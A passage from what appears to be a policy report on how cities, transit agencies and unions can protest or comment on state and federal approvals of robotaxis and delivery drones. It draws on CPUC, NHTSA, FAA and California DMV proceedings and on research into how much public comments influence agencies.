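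The commissioners voted on August 10, 2023, after a six-hour hearing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Massive expansion of driverless robotaxis approved for San Francisco*, Genevieve Shiroma cast the only no vote, because the commission did not have enough information to judge safety. John Reynolds, who had been Cruise's top lawyer, voted in favor. He called the fire department's evidence anecdotal and noted that changing the deployment rules would require a rulemaking.

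The commission also pointed out that cities can write traffic tickets, though San Francisco had already told it that state law gave officers no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation.

According to the newspaper, the opponents won a two-month delay and an acknowledgment that their concerns were real. The permit did not include the limits they wanted, and the city later went to court.

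San Francisco's protest may have had more effect on reporting rules for all companies than on the permit itself. The city had asked the CPUC to collect data on cars that stop in traffic. In late May 2023, the assigned commissioner opened a process to develop new reporting requirements, and in a 2026 filing about the San Francisco power outage, Waymo referred to the CPUC's adopted definition of a "stoppage event." So the city seems to have gotten some of the reporting it wanted. The protest was probably one of several causes, since CPUC staff had separately said they shared the concern about limited data.

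#### Los Angeles and San Mateo County, 2024

South San Francisco, San Mateo County, LADOT, San Francisco's county transportation authority and the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance protested Waymo's next request. San Mateo County complained that a quick review could not "develop the evidence necessary" to understand the local effects, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo is cleared to launch robotaxi service in Los Angeles* (2024). Staff found that none of them had stated proper grounds.

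Ten days later, on the last day allowed, all but South San Francisco asked the commissioners for a review. This is the fullest test of Rule 7.6.3 in a robotaxi case, and it shows how little the rule offers protesters. The commissioners considered only whether staff had broken the law or made an error. As the rule provides, staff wrote the proposed resolution reviewing their own decision. The commissioners adopted Resolution TL-19150 on June 20, 2024, 111 days after the approval, and Waymo could charge for rides throughout.

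A protester who wants a hearing has to identify material facts in dispute. The hearing requests failed because the CPUC accepted only facts about whether the safety plan met the 2020 requirements, so evidence about blocked streets or fire engines did not count. Most local governments will face the same obstacle, even when they have a real factual dispute with Waymo.

LADOT and San Mateo County then sought rehearings. The commissioners denied both requests in October 2024 but revised parts of the resolution to address points the county had raised. In the Los Angeles order, they wrote that the 2020 decision authorized service anywhere "in California," so an expansion to a new place did not require a new proceeding. A protester who argues only in general terms that a city's streets are different is therefore unlikely to succeed.

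### The San Diego request, day by day

| Day | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 28 | Waymo files Advice Letter 4 |
| 20 | February 17 | Protests close: two against, from MTS and its taxi committee; staff count 29 letters in support |
| 27 | February 24 | Waymo replies |
| 28 | February 25 | The CPUC's status page lists the letter as suspended through June 27 |
| 93 | May 1 | Staff ask Waymo about unaccompanied minors and rider safety during disruptions |
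| 107 | May 15 | Waymo files its answers as a supplement |
| 110 | May 18 | Staff open a 10-day protest period on the supplement |
| 120 | May 28 | It closes with eight letters of support and no protests |
| 150 | June 27 | The original suspension period ends |
| 198 | August 14 | Staff approve the request |

MTS met the 20-day deadline because its board had already voted to protest, 13 days before Waymo filed. Its chief executive therefore did not have to wait for another board meeting. Other public bodies could also vote in advance.

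The resolution's content was less helpful. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera proposed it, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). Times of San Diego reported that it urged the legislature and governor to restore local control and let communities vote on driverless services. Those were reasonable requests to make of politicians, but CPUC staff could not grant them, and MTS repeated the argument for local control in its protest. MTS also argued that Waymo would harm the taxi trade and that stalled cars could block buses and trolleys. The taxi committee wrote about jobs and the lighter regulation of app-based rides.

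Waymo (2026) replied, correctly, that neither body had disputed the completeness of its application or the adequacy of its safety plan. That decided the outcome. Staff found that both protests sought to reopen the 2020 decision.

The letters of support did not formally matter either, because staff were checking the plan rather than counting opinions. Staff did show some leniency toward them, since by Waymo's account one of the 29 letters arrived a week after the deadline.

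The supplement gave MTS a better opportunity to protest than the original letter had. A protest at that stage may address only the new material, which included Waymo's procedures for major disruptions, the subject closest to MTS's concern. The company must send a supplement to everyone who protested the original. But the 10-day window included the Memorial Day weekend, leaving seven full working days after the notice, and neither San Diego body protested.

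It is harder to explain why staff then took another 78 days. Electrek's *Waymo wins California approval to expand robotaxis across 18 counties* (2026) reports that they had extended the suspension to September 25. That would normally require Waymo's written agreement, so Waymo presumably gave it. The 150-day limit on staff review is evidently not strict, and it did not protect San Diego.

MTS had until August 24 to ask the commissioners to review the approval. There is no public sign that it or anyone else did. On August 21, Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, already described the approval as final. MTS may have judged a review pointless, since it would not have stopped the service and the protesters who got one in 2024 lost. But the general order provides for rehearing of a resolution that the commissioners have adopted, and without a request for review there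 was no resolution. By letting the deadline pass, MTS probably also closed off its route to court.

### Whether the protest prompted the staff's questions

Staff dismissed the MTS protest but asked Waymo about a subject MTS had raised. This suggests that the protest had a substantive effect despite failing on form, though the dates make that less convincing.

The CPUC's rulemaking had already taken up the San Francisco outage that MTS cited. The exhibit list in a union's *Appendix to Complaint* dates the judge's emails to January 6 and 12, before the MTS board voted.

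The staff's other question was about children riding alone, which neither San Diego protest had raised. On March 27, however, the SEIU had filed a formal complaint alleging that Waymo carried unaccompanied minors in breach of the 2020 decision and its own safety plan, according to a CPUC (2026) ruling in that case. Staff questioned Waymo five weeks later. Their decision doesn't mention the complaint, but it is a more likely source for the question than anything in the protest file. If staff took this question from another case at the commission, they could easily have taken the other one the same way.

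MTS may still have contributed. Staff had read its protest, which may have been one reason they raised the outage in this file as well as in the rulemaking. Their internal emails might settle the point. On the public record, though, the supplement counts as information whose release can't be clearly credited to anyone.

The staff's position on scope is clearer. They assigned the danger of blocked trolley lines to the DMV, but they treated the safety of a rider in the car during a disruption as a proper subject for the safety plan and wanted to "further develop the record" on it. MTS was also worried about stalled cars, but it wrote about their effect on trolleys rather than on the people inside the cars.

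### The same concern, drafted two ways

A protest like this one would probably fail:

> We oppose Waymo's expansion to San Diego. During the San Francisco blackout, its cars stopped in the street. Here they could stop on trolley tracks and strand thousands of transit riders. The region should decide whether and where these vehicles operate. Please deny the request.

Everything in it may be true, but it names no permitted ground and doesn't mention the safety plan. It also asks staff for something they have no power to grant. The alternative below raises the same danger as an omission from the plan:

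> We protest Waymo Advice Letter 0004 under Rule 7.4.2(3) of General Order 96-B because it omits material information. The Deployment Decision requires Waymo to explain how it will reduce risks to passengers and respond to unsafe situations outside the car. Section VI of the updated plan covers adverse events but does not explain how Waymo would get a rider out of a car that has stopped on trolley tracks while signals and phone service are down. The attached map shows the street-level crossings in the proposed service area. We ask staff to require a supplement on this point before deciding, and to reject the letter if the omission remains.

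The drafter must read the whole plan first to make sure the sentence about Section VI is accurate. In its cover letter, Waymo described a team that prepares for disruptions and wrote that it was still exploring closer coordination with local emergency managers. That coordination is a place to look for a gap, though the plan itself may fill it. If facts are in dispute, the protest should also request a hearing, identify those facts and explain why they matter to the plan. Otherwise the protester waives any right to a hearing.

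The second version might still fail. In 2024 the taxi workers argued that the plan dealt inadequately with emergency responders, and the commission answered that the 2020 decision didn't require the plan to cover them. A protester needs to find a gap in the plan's coverage of one of the eight required topics, but those topics are broad enough that Waymo can usually point to a paragraph that touches on each.

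A protester has some room to challenge the quality of a company's plan. In 2024 staff found Waymo's plan "complete and reasonable for its planned service." In 2026 they found it complete but did not say whether it was reasonable. A protester could cite the earlier wording and argue that a plan written around San Francisco is not reasonable for a city with San Diego's trolley crossings. This is a better way to raise local conditions than asking for a local veto, but no one seems to have tried it, and staff might respond that they only have to check for completeness.

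Even if the redraft worked, it would most likely lead to a supplement and a few more weeks of review. It also leaves out much of what MTS cared about, because a plan for getting a rider out of a stalled car doesn't help the people waiting on the trolley behind it. That concern belongs with the DMV, which had approved Waymo's San Diego territory 68 days before the CPUC's protest period opened.

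## Commenting on federal exemptions, drone approvals and vehicle rules

On December 3, 2025, twelve days after approving Waymo's San Diego territory, the DMV opened a 15-day comment period on new rules for every driverless vehicle in California. The DMV has no comment procedure for individual permits, so San Diego's transit agency could formally comment to the DMV only on the rules. Federal agencies take comments on some individual approvals as well as on general rules. They have no list of permitted grounds like the CPUC's, but they have to answer only some of the comments they receive.

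### How notice and comment works

A federal rulemaking normally runs like this:

1. The agency publishes a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal. The notice describes the proposal, cites the legal authority for it and sets a deadline.
2. The agency opens a docket, an online file on Regulations.gov that holds the proposal, the supporting documents and the comments.
3. People comment. NHTSA limits a comment on a rule to 15 pages but allows attachments of any length, so the argument goes in the comment and the evidence behind it.
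4. The agency reads the comments and publishes a final rule with its reasons, including its answers to the significant comments.
5. The rule takes effect, usually at least 30 days later.

Agencies can extend the comment deadline but don't have to. In 2026 NHTSA gave the carmakers' association 30 more days to comment on one rule, while the FAA refused requests for more time on its main drone rule.

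Courts decide which comments are "significant" enough that an agency must answer them. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court said these are comments whose points, if true, would be relevant to the decision and require a change in the proposal. The commenter must also give the facts or reasoning behind the claim. An agency may be able to answer a hundred letters calling robotaxis dangerous in one sentence, but it must properly answer a single letter showing an error in its test data. The Supreme Court enforced the duty to answer in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), when it put an air pollution rule on hold because the agency had probably not given a reasoned reply to comments on one issue.

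A comment must also be about the proposal. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards No. 216; Roof Crush Resistance* (2026) repealed an obsolete standard. The agency had received one comment, which it set aside as out of scope.

The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning it can differ from the draft only in ways that a careful reader of the notice could have anticipated. An agency that wants to go further has to publish again and take new comments, so a city is unlikely to get anything in that round that the notice didn't mention. A city that likes a provision in the draft should write in to say so, because companies may be asking the agency to remove it.

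These duties apply to rulemakings. An exemption for one company's vehicle is an adjudication, and the right to comment on it comes from the federal vehicle safety law, which requires notice, an opportunity to comment and a published decision. NHTSA must give reasons, and a court could overturn a decision that ignored a serious problem. Still, the agency probably has more freedom to ignore comments on an exemption than on a rule.

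### Vehicles without steering wheels or pedals

Part 555 of NHTSA's regulations governs the temporary exemptions that vehicles without driver controls need. Robotaxi companies can argue that the federal standards would keep them from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one. NHTSA must also find that the exemption is in the public interest. An exemption granted on this basis covers up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years.

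Few petitions have reached a decision. By 2025 only one company, Nuro, had received a Part 555 exemption for an autonomous vehicle, according to CBT News. Its small delivery vehicle carries no people. In 2020 NHTSA required Nuro to report on its operations and to do outreach in the communities where it would deliver, a condition aimed directly at third parties.

General Motors petitioned NHTSA in 2018 and withdrew in 2020, then petitioned again in 2022 and withdrew in October 2024, according to ProgramBusiness' *U.S. Seeks Public Comment on Zoox Petition to Deploy Robotaxis*. The second petition was for the Cruise Origin, and San Francisco filed comments on it twice. NHTSA never ruled on that petition. GM had shelved the Origin a few months before withdrawing, citing cost and regulatory uncertainty. The comments can't be credited with much of the company's delay, since Cruise had also lost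 its California permits in 2023 and was in no position to expand.

#### The Zoox petition

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, applied in August 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors and brake pedals. NHTSA requested more information, then published *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) on March 11, with 30 days for comment. The agency asked whether it should approve the application and, if so, on what terms. The terms matter more to a city or union that opposes the exemption but expects NHTSA to grant it.

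The docket received 120 comments. The technology trade group CTA, the free-market think tank R Street Institute (2026), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (*Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*) supported Zoox, while several unions opposed it.

NHTSA granted the exemption, effective July 31, less than four months after comments closed. The table compares the requests in *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards* (2026), by the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department, with the exemption's conditions as described in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) and in *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson.

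| The federation's request | What NHTSA did |
|---|---|
| Deny the exemption | Granted it for two years |
| Make Zoox keep operational control of its vehicles at all times | Barred sales to the public; required trained remote assistants, based in the United States, to be available at all times |
| Approve any change to the operational design domain in advance | Put the operating conditions in an authorization that NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke |
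| Require data on malfunctions, remote interventions and clusters of stalled cars | Required monthly reports on disengagements, lane departures and traffic citations, plus reports of crashes and inappropriate stops |
| Require reporting on the safety workforce | Not among the main conditions Baker Donelson lists |
| Ban marketing to public transit agencies | Not among the main conditions Baker Donelson lists |

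This counts as "conditions added" on the outcome scale, and also as "information released" because Zoox must publish maps of where its vehicles operate. The conditions are fairly close to what the federation requested, but NHTSA had announced in June 2025, ten months before the federation wrote, that it would put exempted driverless vehicles under continuing oversight with adjustable terms. The agency also wanted the data for the national standard it is developing for driving systems. The comments may have affected details such as which events Zoox reports.

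The applicant has more chance to shape the terms of an exemption than the public does. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, the agency discusses proposed conditions with the company before granting an exemption and tries not to burden it unduly. The guidance describes no such step for commenters, who have to propose conditions before seeing any.

#### What a comment on an exemption can achieve

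NHTSA's view of its own authority limits what opponents can win. In the Zoox decision, the agency wrote that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when ruling on an exemption, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Because no federal performance requirements exist for the software that replaces the driver, NHTSA compares the vehicles, asking, for instance, whether a Zoox stops as quickly as a car with a brake pedal.

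A comment arguing that Zoox's software drives badly is therefore unlikely to defeat an exemption, but it can support conditions, which NHTSA may set to make sure that an exemption is in the public interest. The federation made both kinds of argument in its letter. It said that passengers might be trapped after a crash, which concerns the vehicle, and that Zoox had not described its operating limits in enough detail, which mostly concerns the driving system. It cited no test or incident to support either claim.

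Local bodies could have done better on the first point. The docket includes Zoox's rescue sheet, emergency response guide and first responder training (NHTSA, 2026). A fire department could have tested whether its crews could follow those instructions to open the doors and cut power, and reported any problems. Few other commenters could supply that evidence. However, Zoox had asked for confidential treatment of parts of its material, so a reviewer would have had to work from redacted versions.

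NHTSA can modify a company's operating authorization by letter, for example to add a city. It puts the new version in the docket, but the guidance describes no new comment period. Any interested person, including someone who lives where Zoox plans to go next, can petition NHTSA to modify or end the exemption on the grounds that it no longer serves the public interest or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. NHTSA must publish notice of the petition and of its decision. Zoox also still needs state and local approvals.

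#### Pending petitions and the rules that may replace them

Another comment period should follow on Robomart's application for an exemption for a low-speed driverless vehicle. At the end of July, NHTSA was still evaluating the application and promised a separate notice asking for comments, according to its *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Axios reported in August that Tesla had not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, which also lacks a steering wheel and pedals, and was relying on the administration to remove the rules in its way.

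Between March and June 2026, NHTSA proposed changes to five standards, including those on wipers and brakes, so that they would no longer require equipment that only a human driver uses. It plans more changes, and says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once they are finished. A union that wants a say over vehicles without driver controls should comment on these technical proposals, because they may end the exemption petitions on which it can now comment.

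In March NHTSA also began work on performance requirements for driving systems, described in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). Arguments about how well the software drives belong in that proceeding. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison expects the first standards by the end of the Trump administration.

### Delivery drones in College Station

Texas law leaves cities almost no power over drones, so College Station, where Amazon tested drone delivery, had to take its noise complaints to the FAA. When the FAA decides on drone delivery, it publishes a draft environmental assessment, which estimates effects such as noise, and usually takes comments on it. It then either finds no significant impact or prepares a much longer study. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind these reviews, does not require a comment period on the shorter assessment,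 but the FAA promised to address all substantive comments on a 2025 assessment for an Amazon site in Richardson, Texas, according to Richardson Today.

The FAA first cleared the College Station service in *Amazon Prime Air Drone Package Delivery Operations in College Station, Texas* (2022). According to UAS Vision's *Noise Complaints Ground Amazon's Delivery Drones in Texas*, locals had asked Amazon to fly the drones for them so they could judge the noise. Amazon refused, saying the FAA had not yet allowed the drones to fly, so people had to form a view of the noise before they could hear it.

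In May 2024, Amazon asked to increase its drone flights in College Station from 200 to 469 a day, extend its hours and use a new drone, the MK30. The FAA published its *Draft Supplemental Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in College Station, Texas* (2024) for comment. At a council meeting in June, ten people spoke and six wrote in, all against the application, according to *College Station City Council Does Not Support Amazon's FAA*. The city manager had measured the drones at 47 to 61 decibels, The Star reported in *Amazon's delivery drones are too loud for the residents* (2024).

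Mayor John Nichols then wrote to the FAA for the council (Nichols, 2024). According to Flying's *Texans Push Back on Amazon's Proposed Drone Delivery Expansion*, he asked the agency to delay the extra flights and longer hours until Amazon reduced the noise. He supported the MK30, which Amazon expected to be 40 percent quieter. The FAA received about 150 negative comments on the draft.

The FAA approved the expansion anyway. Its *Final Supplemental Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* (September 2024) concluded that the expansion would have no significant effect. This case is graded "answered only."

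The FAA's noise measure explains much of this. The agency averages sound over 24 hours, adding 10 decibels to anything at night, and generally treats noise as significant only where a project raises that average by at least 1.5 decibels to 65 or more. Suppose all 469 daily deliveries passed over the same house twice, by day, at the city's top reading of 61 decibels for 30 seconds each time. Most people would find living there miserable, with almost eight hours of drone noise a day, but the daily average from the drones would be only about 56 decibels, well below the threshold.

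A comment about annoyance, however justified, therefore doesn't challenge the finding. A comment with a chance of success would dispute the inputs, for example by showing that the assessment used a sound level lower than the one measured on the ground, counted too few flights over a street, or left out a school. In College Station, correcting the inputs would probably not have changed the finding, so it may have been better to argue for alternatives, such as moving the depot.

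The noise stopped because Amazon shut the service down. Nichols said the company had chosen to move on to the next phase of its drone program, according to Flying's *Amazon Ends Drone Delivery in Texas City*. The complaints very likely made the site less attractive, and the city had worked with Amazon to look for another one, but the company made the decision and the FAA's approval remained in place. A city in the same position may get further by pressing the company about its location than by pressing the FAA about the flights.

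### The federal rule on flights beyond the pilot's sight

Most drone operators must keep their aircraft in view unless the FAA gives special permission. In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration proposed a general rule, known as Part 108, that would make flights beyond the operator's view routine. The FAA missed the February 1, 2026, deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule.

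DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay to a dispute over right of way. The proposal would change which aircraft has to yield when a drone and a crewed plane meet at low altitude. The FAA reopened the comment period twice, and the second time, in early 2026, it refused requests to extend it, according to an FAA notice. Agencies reopen comment periods when they are considering changes that the first notice may not cover. The comments on right of way therefore rate at least "delayed", and possibly more, depending on the final text.

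On July 10, 2026, the FAA sent its final Part 108 drone rule to the White House office that reviews major regulations, one of the last steps before publication (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The text was not yet public. A town facing a drone depot should check whether the rule has been published, because it could change how much the FAA reviews each local operation.

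### California's rewrite of its driverless vehicle rules

California's rulemaking law gives commenters more than federal law does. An agency must take comments for at least 45 days, then summarize every objection or recommendation aimed at the proposal and explain how it changed the text in response or why it didn't. If it changes the draft in ways sufficiently related to the original, it must take comments on the changes for at least 15 more days.

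The DMV held three rounds of public comment: April 25 to June 9, 2025; December 3 to 18, 2025; and January 21 to February 5, 2026. The last round opened six days after San Diego's transit board passed its resolution, and by then the DMV was only required to consider comments on its latest changes.

Companies, unions, local governments and residents commented in the first round, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains what the department changed afterwards.

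| Change after the first draft | DMV's reason | Whose position it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Truck companies no longer have to submit every route and local road | Comments that this would be a burden as fleets grow | Truck developers |
| Reports of system failures replace reports of every disengagement, meaning each time a test driver took over or the system switched off | Stakeholders wanted to avoid reporting routine events | Developers |
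| Companies describe their safety case, the argument that a vehicle is safe, without submitting all the evidence | The evidence may be technical and voluminous | Developers |
| Definitions of remote staff follow an engineering society's standard | Comments from "the autonomous vehicle industry" | Developers |
| Duties to clear emergency zones match a 2024 state law | Comments that the draft went further than the law | Probably developers |
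| Testing permits still last two years | Stakeholder feedback | Probably developers |
| Small driverless buses may carry passengers in partnership with public bodies or universities | A way for companies and public bodies to explore new services | Transit agencies, universities and shuttle makers |

Most of these changes favor the companies. The only specific sources the statement names for changes to definitions and testing permits are the industry and manufacturers. Elsewhere it refers to "stakeholders" or "commenters," which could include cities, though a city is unlikely to have asked for fewer routes on file.

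The DMV did insist on keeping driverless heavy trucks off local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, citing neighborhoods and school zones. It allowed exceptions for direct routes between places such as depots and charging stations.

The state approved the final rules on April 28, 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes several provisions that cities had long wanted. Local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Companies must also answer first responders within 30 seconds and report immobilized vehicles. Police can send companies notices of traffic violations. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. San Francisco had sought much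 the same limits from the CPUC in 2023.

Overall, the new rules rate "conditions added" for third parties, but only partly because of comments on the drafts. The emergency zones come from the 2024 law, and the first draft already covered immobilized vehicles and violation notices. Local governments seem to have gained more from the legislature, and perhaps from talking to the DMV before April 2025, than from the formal comment periods. After April 2025, they mainly had to defend the draft against companies that wanted it loosened.

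### Approvals with no comment period

Some federal decisions that matter to cities give the public no chance to comment first.

**Research and demonstration exemptions.** NHTSA can exempt vehicles for testing or display under a separate program, in which it negotiates with the applicant and decides by letter. From 2016 through 2025 it approved more than 460 imported driverless vehicles this way, for projects in over 130 cities. In April 2025 it opened the program to vehicles built in the United States, and Zoox received the first such exemption that August, according to NHTSA. Zoox could therefore give the public free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco before anyone could comment on its Part 555 application. NHTSA's letter mentions press releases and community outreach, which would inform the public about the vehicles.

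Federal law lets an agency put a rule into effect before taking comments if it finds good cause to skip the usual notice. NHTSA did this on July 31, 2026, when it changed Part 555 so that an exemption can cover vehicles a company has already built. The change took effect immediately, and NHTSA asked for comments afterwards. Commenters can still win changes in the final version, but companies may already be using the rule. NHTSA gave the carmakers extra time on this rule.

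A robotaxi based on an ordinary car, with its steering wheel and pedals in place, meets federal standards and needs no exemption, so NHTSA opens no docket for it. Waymo's converted cars reached San Diego this way. If NHTSA finishes rewriting its standards, vehicles without manual controls won't need an exemption either.

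## What studies find about the influence of public comments

A single docket, such as the one on Zoox's exemption, rarely shows whether a comment changed anything, so researchers compare many rules at once. Their results suggest that agencies revise proposals in response to comments, usually in modest ways. Organizations that write specific, technical comments and already support the direction of the rule gain the most. Sending a large number of letters seems to add little influence.

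Almost all of this work concerns federal rules, so it fits an FAA drone rule better than a robotaxi permit.

### How researchers measure influence

Nobody can observe what an agency would have done without a particular comment. Most studies therefore measure whether commenters got what they asked for and treat that as indirect evidence of influence.

The oldest method is hand-coding. A reader lists the requests in a comment, compares the proposed rule with the final one, and scores how much the rule changed in the requested direction. It takes less work to count how often the agency cites a commenter when explaining the final rule. Text matching looks for wording that appears in a comment and in the final rule but not in the proposal, usually in phrases of ten words, which rarely match by chance. In some of the newest studies, a language model reads the comment and both versions of the rule,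 then labels the outcome.

Suppose a city asks an agency to cap robotaxi fleets at 200 cars. The older methods can disagree about how the city did:

| What the agency does | Hand-coding | Counting citations | Text matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the cap in its own words without naming the city | Success | Missed | Missed |
| Quotes the request at length and refuses it | Failure | Success | Success, if the count includes the agency's explanation |
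| Adds a cap it had already decided on, and cites the city | Success | Success | Depends on the wording |

None of these methods can tell the last case from real influence, and neither can a language model that sees only the same documents.

### Whose requests match the final rule

The early evidence conflicted. In a 1998 article, the political scientist Marissa Golden examined comments on eleven proposed rules at three federal agencies, including NHTSA. Businesses submitted many of the comments, but Golden found no clear sign that the agencies favored them. Eleven rules are too few to show how often any kind of commenter influences a rule.

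*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined over 30 transportation and labor rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments. These findings are discouraging for a city or union commenting to a transportation agency.

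The result may not hold for rules that attract public attention. *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord's study of organized pressure on federal agencies, found no advantage for business coalitions in a sample weighted toward contentious rules. A rule on driverless trucks would probably be somewhere between the two samples in how contentious it is.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) followed the EPA's standards for toxic air emissions from the agency's first contacts with outsiders until after the final rule. Industry dominated these contacts throughout, and its lead over public interest groups was greatest before the EPA had published a proposal. A study that starts with the proposal misses whatever industry won in those earlier conversations. The evidence comes from one program, in a field where companies hold much of the technical data. It also counts contacts,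 which measures access to the agency rather than effect on the rules.

Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, collected 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that tightened financial regulation. They matched 52,672 of the comments to organizations whose wealth they could look up, which gave them enough data to compare organizations of the same kind. Within every kind, richer organizations were more likely to comment. About 12 percent of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2 percent of credit unions and 0.2 percent of most other nonprofits.

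Among companies that commented, wealthier ones also had more of their wording appear in final rules. Technical and legal sophistication seemed to explain much of this, while campaign donations and lobbying budgets explained little. Nonprofits with more volunteers did no better than those with fewer.

The measure covers the agency's explanation as well as the binding text, so an agency that quotes a request only to refuse it can raise the commenter's score. Longer comments also contain more technical terms and more phrases that might match, which probably accounts for part of the link. Carpenter and colleagues read the highest-scoring comments and found real changes behind them, but they don't claim to prove that the comments caused the changes. They left out comments from individuals, so their results can't be applied directly to a resident writing alone.

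Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research on wealth had mixed results. One study of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules found that the agency was more likely to cite organizations that spent more on lobbying it. Another, covering thousands of comments to the SEC, found no link between an organization's resources and the policy changes it won. The findings may differ because the first study measured citations and the second measured policy changes.

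*Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) covers 786,197 comments to the EPA and measures the agency's response for each obligation in a rule, such as a threshold, a deadline or a reporting duty. It finds that the inequality arises mainly "upstream" of the agency's response, because some groups are better able than others to address particular obligations. This fits the Dodd-Frank result fairly well. If the main obstacle is writing a usable comment, a city with a good engineer and a lawyer can overcome much of it, whereas it could do little about an agency that simply preferred companies.

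### What a large number of letters adds

In *Lost in the Flood*, Balla, Beck and colleagues studied 1,049 mass comment campaigns on 22 EPA rules from 2012 to 2017. Each campaign was a batch of identical or nearly identical comments sponsored by an organization. The EPA responded to the vast majority of campaigns, though it cited them less often than other comments. The content of the final rules had little consistent relation to what the campaigns had asked for.

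Judge-Lord objects to the comparison between form letters and technical comments. The Sierra Club sends the EPA form letters from its supporters to add weight to a long technical comment from its lawyers. A study that scores the two separately can't show whether the letters make the lawyers' comment more influential. Balla and colleagues also counted each organization's campaign separately, although groups on the same side often work together, so a single joint effort could appear in the data dozens of times.

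Judge-Lord grouped organizations into coalitions and had assistants score each coalition from 2 (the final rule changed mostly as the coalition had asked) to −2 (the rule moved the opposite way). The main models cover 228 coalitions, including organizations that lobbied alone.

Public interest coalitions that ran campaigns scored about one point lower than those that didn't. Groups may save campaigns for fights they expect to lose, or run them partly to recruit members, so this gap doesn't show that campaigns backfire. When Judge-Lord compared the same organization across different rules, it still did no better with a campaign. In some versions of the model, campaigns approaching a million letters may help, but the estimates are unstable.

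For example, fifteen environmental groups gathered about 944,000 comments in support of a 2015 EPA rule on which waters federal law protects, and got some of the changes they wanted. A coalition of three groups that ran no comment campaign was rated equally successful in an earlier EPA rulemaking on fine particle pollution.

Supporting the proposed rule was the strongest predictor of success. Coalitions that did so scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents on a scale from −2 to 2. Many final rules are the same as the proposal, so supporters "succeed" even if nobody reads their comments. Agencies may also be more willing to take suggestions from people who share their aims. A raw success rate therefore reflects agreement with the agency as well as influence.

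Campaigns can still work through politicians. According to Judge-Lord, officials said that thousands of comments supporting the Federal Trade Commission's Do Not Call rule had "scared off" members of Congress whom the telemarketing industry was counting on to stop it. The statistical evidence for this route is weak. Judge-Lord writes in the summary that coalitions do better when more legislators back them, but the estimated gain is about 0.01 points per legislator, which is indistinguishable from zero. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006), a study of forty rules and 1,444 interest group comments, found that attention from Congress limited what interest groups could win. Bringing in its congressional delegation may therefore help a city mainly to block a company's request.

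### Is the comment period theater?

In 1992, E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, gave the best-known version of the skeptical view by comparing notice and comment to Kabuki theater, a stylized performance of something that takes place elsewhere. On this view, agencies and interest groups settle most of a rule's content before the agency proposes it, and the comment period mainly produces a record that the agency can defend in court.

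The research on air toxics rules supports the first half of the argument. Important lobbying also happens after the comment period closes, including during the White House budget office's review, which the FAA's drone rule entered in July 2026. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when interest groups lobbied the office, and more likely still when only business groups did. Lobbying by public interest groups alone had no such association.

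*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change. Most of those cases would rate "answered only" on the outcome scale, though some of the commenters presumably wanted the text left alone.

Public comments appear to influence some agency decisions. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often.

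*DOCKET* (2026) used a language model to label 1,000 pairs of comments and rule provisions. In 13.8 percent of the pairs, the final rule adopted specific wording from the comment, and in another 15.8 percent the agency addressed the concern in its own words. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4 percent, and the rest showed no evidence of influence. A human checker confirmed 80 percent of the labels for adopted wording. Every provision in the sample had changed or was new, so comments presumably succeed less often across all the provisions people complain about.

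These studies count different things, and none rules out that the agency had already planned the change. But the adopted wording would be hard to explain if officials ignored public comments.

Agreement among commenters also seems to help. Haeder and Yackee argue that lobbying works best when groups agree, which is consistent with the finding about business acting alone. According to a Niskanen Center summary, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies were especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organizations.

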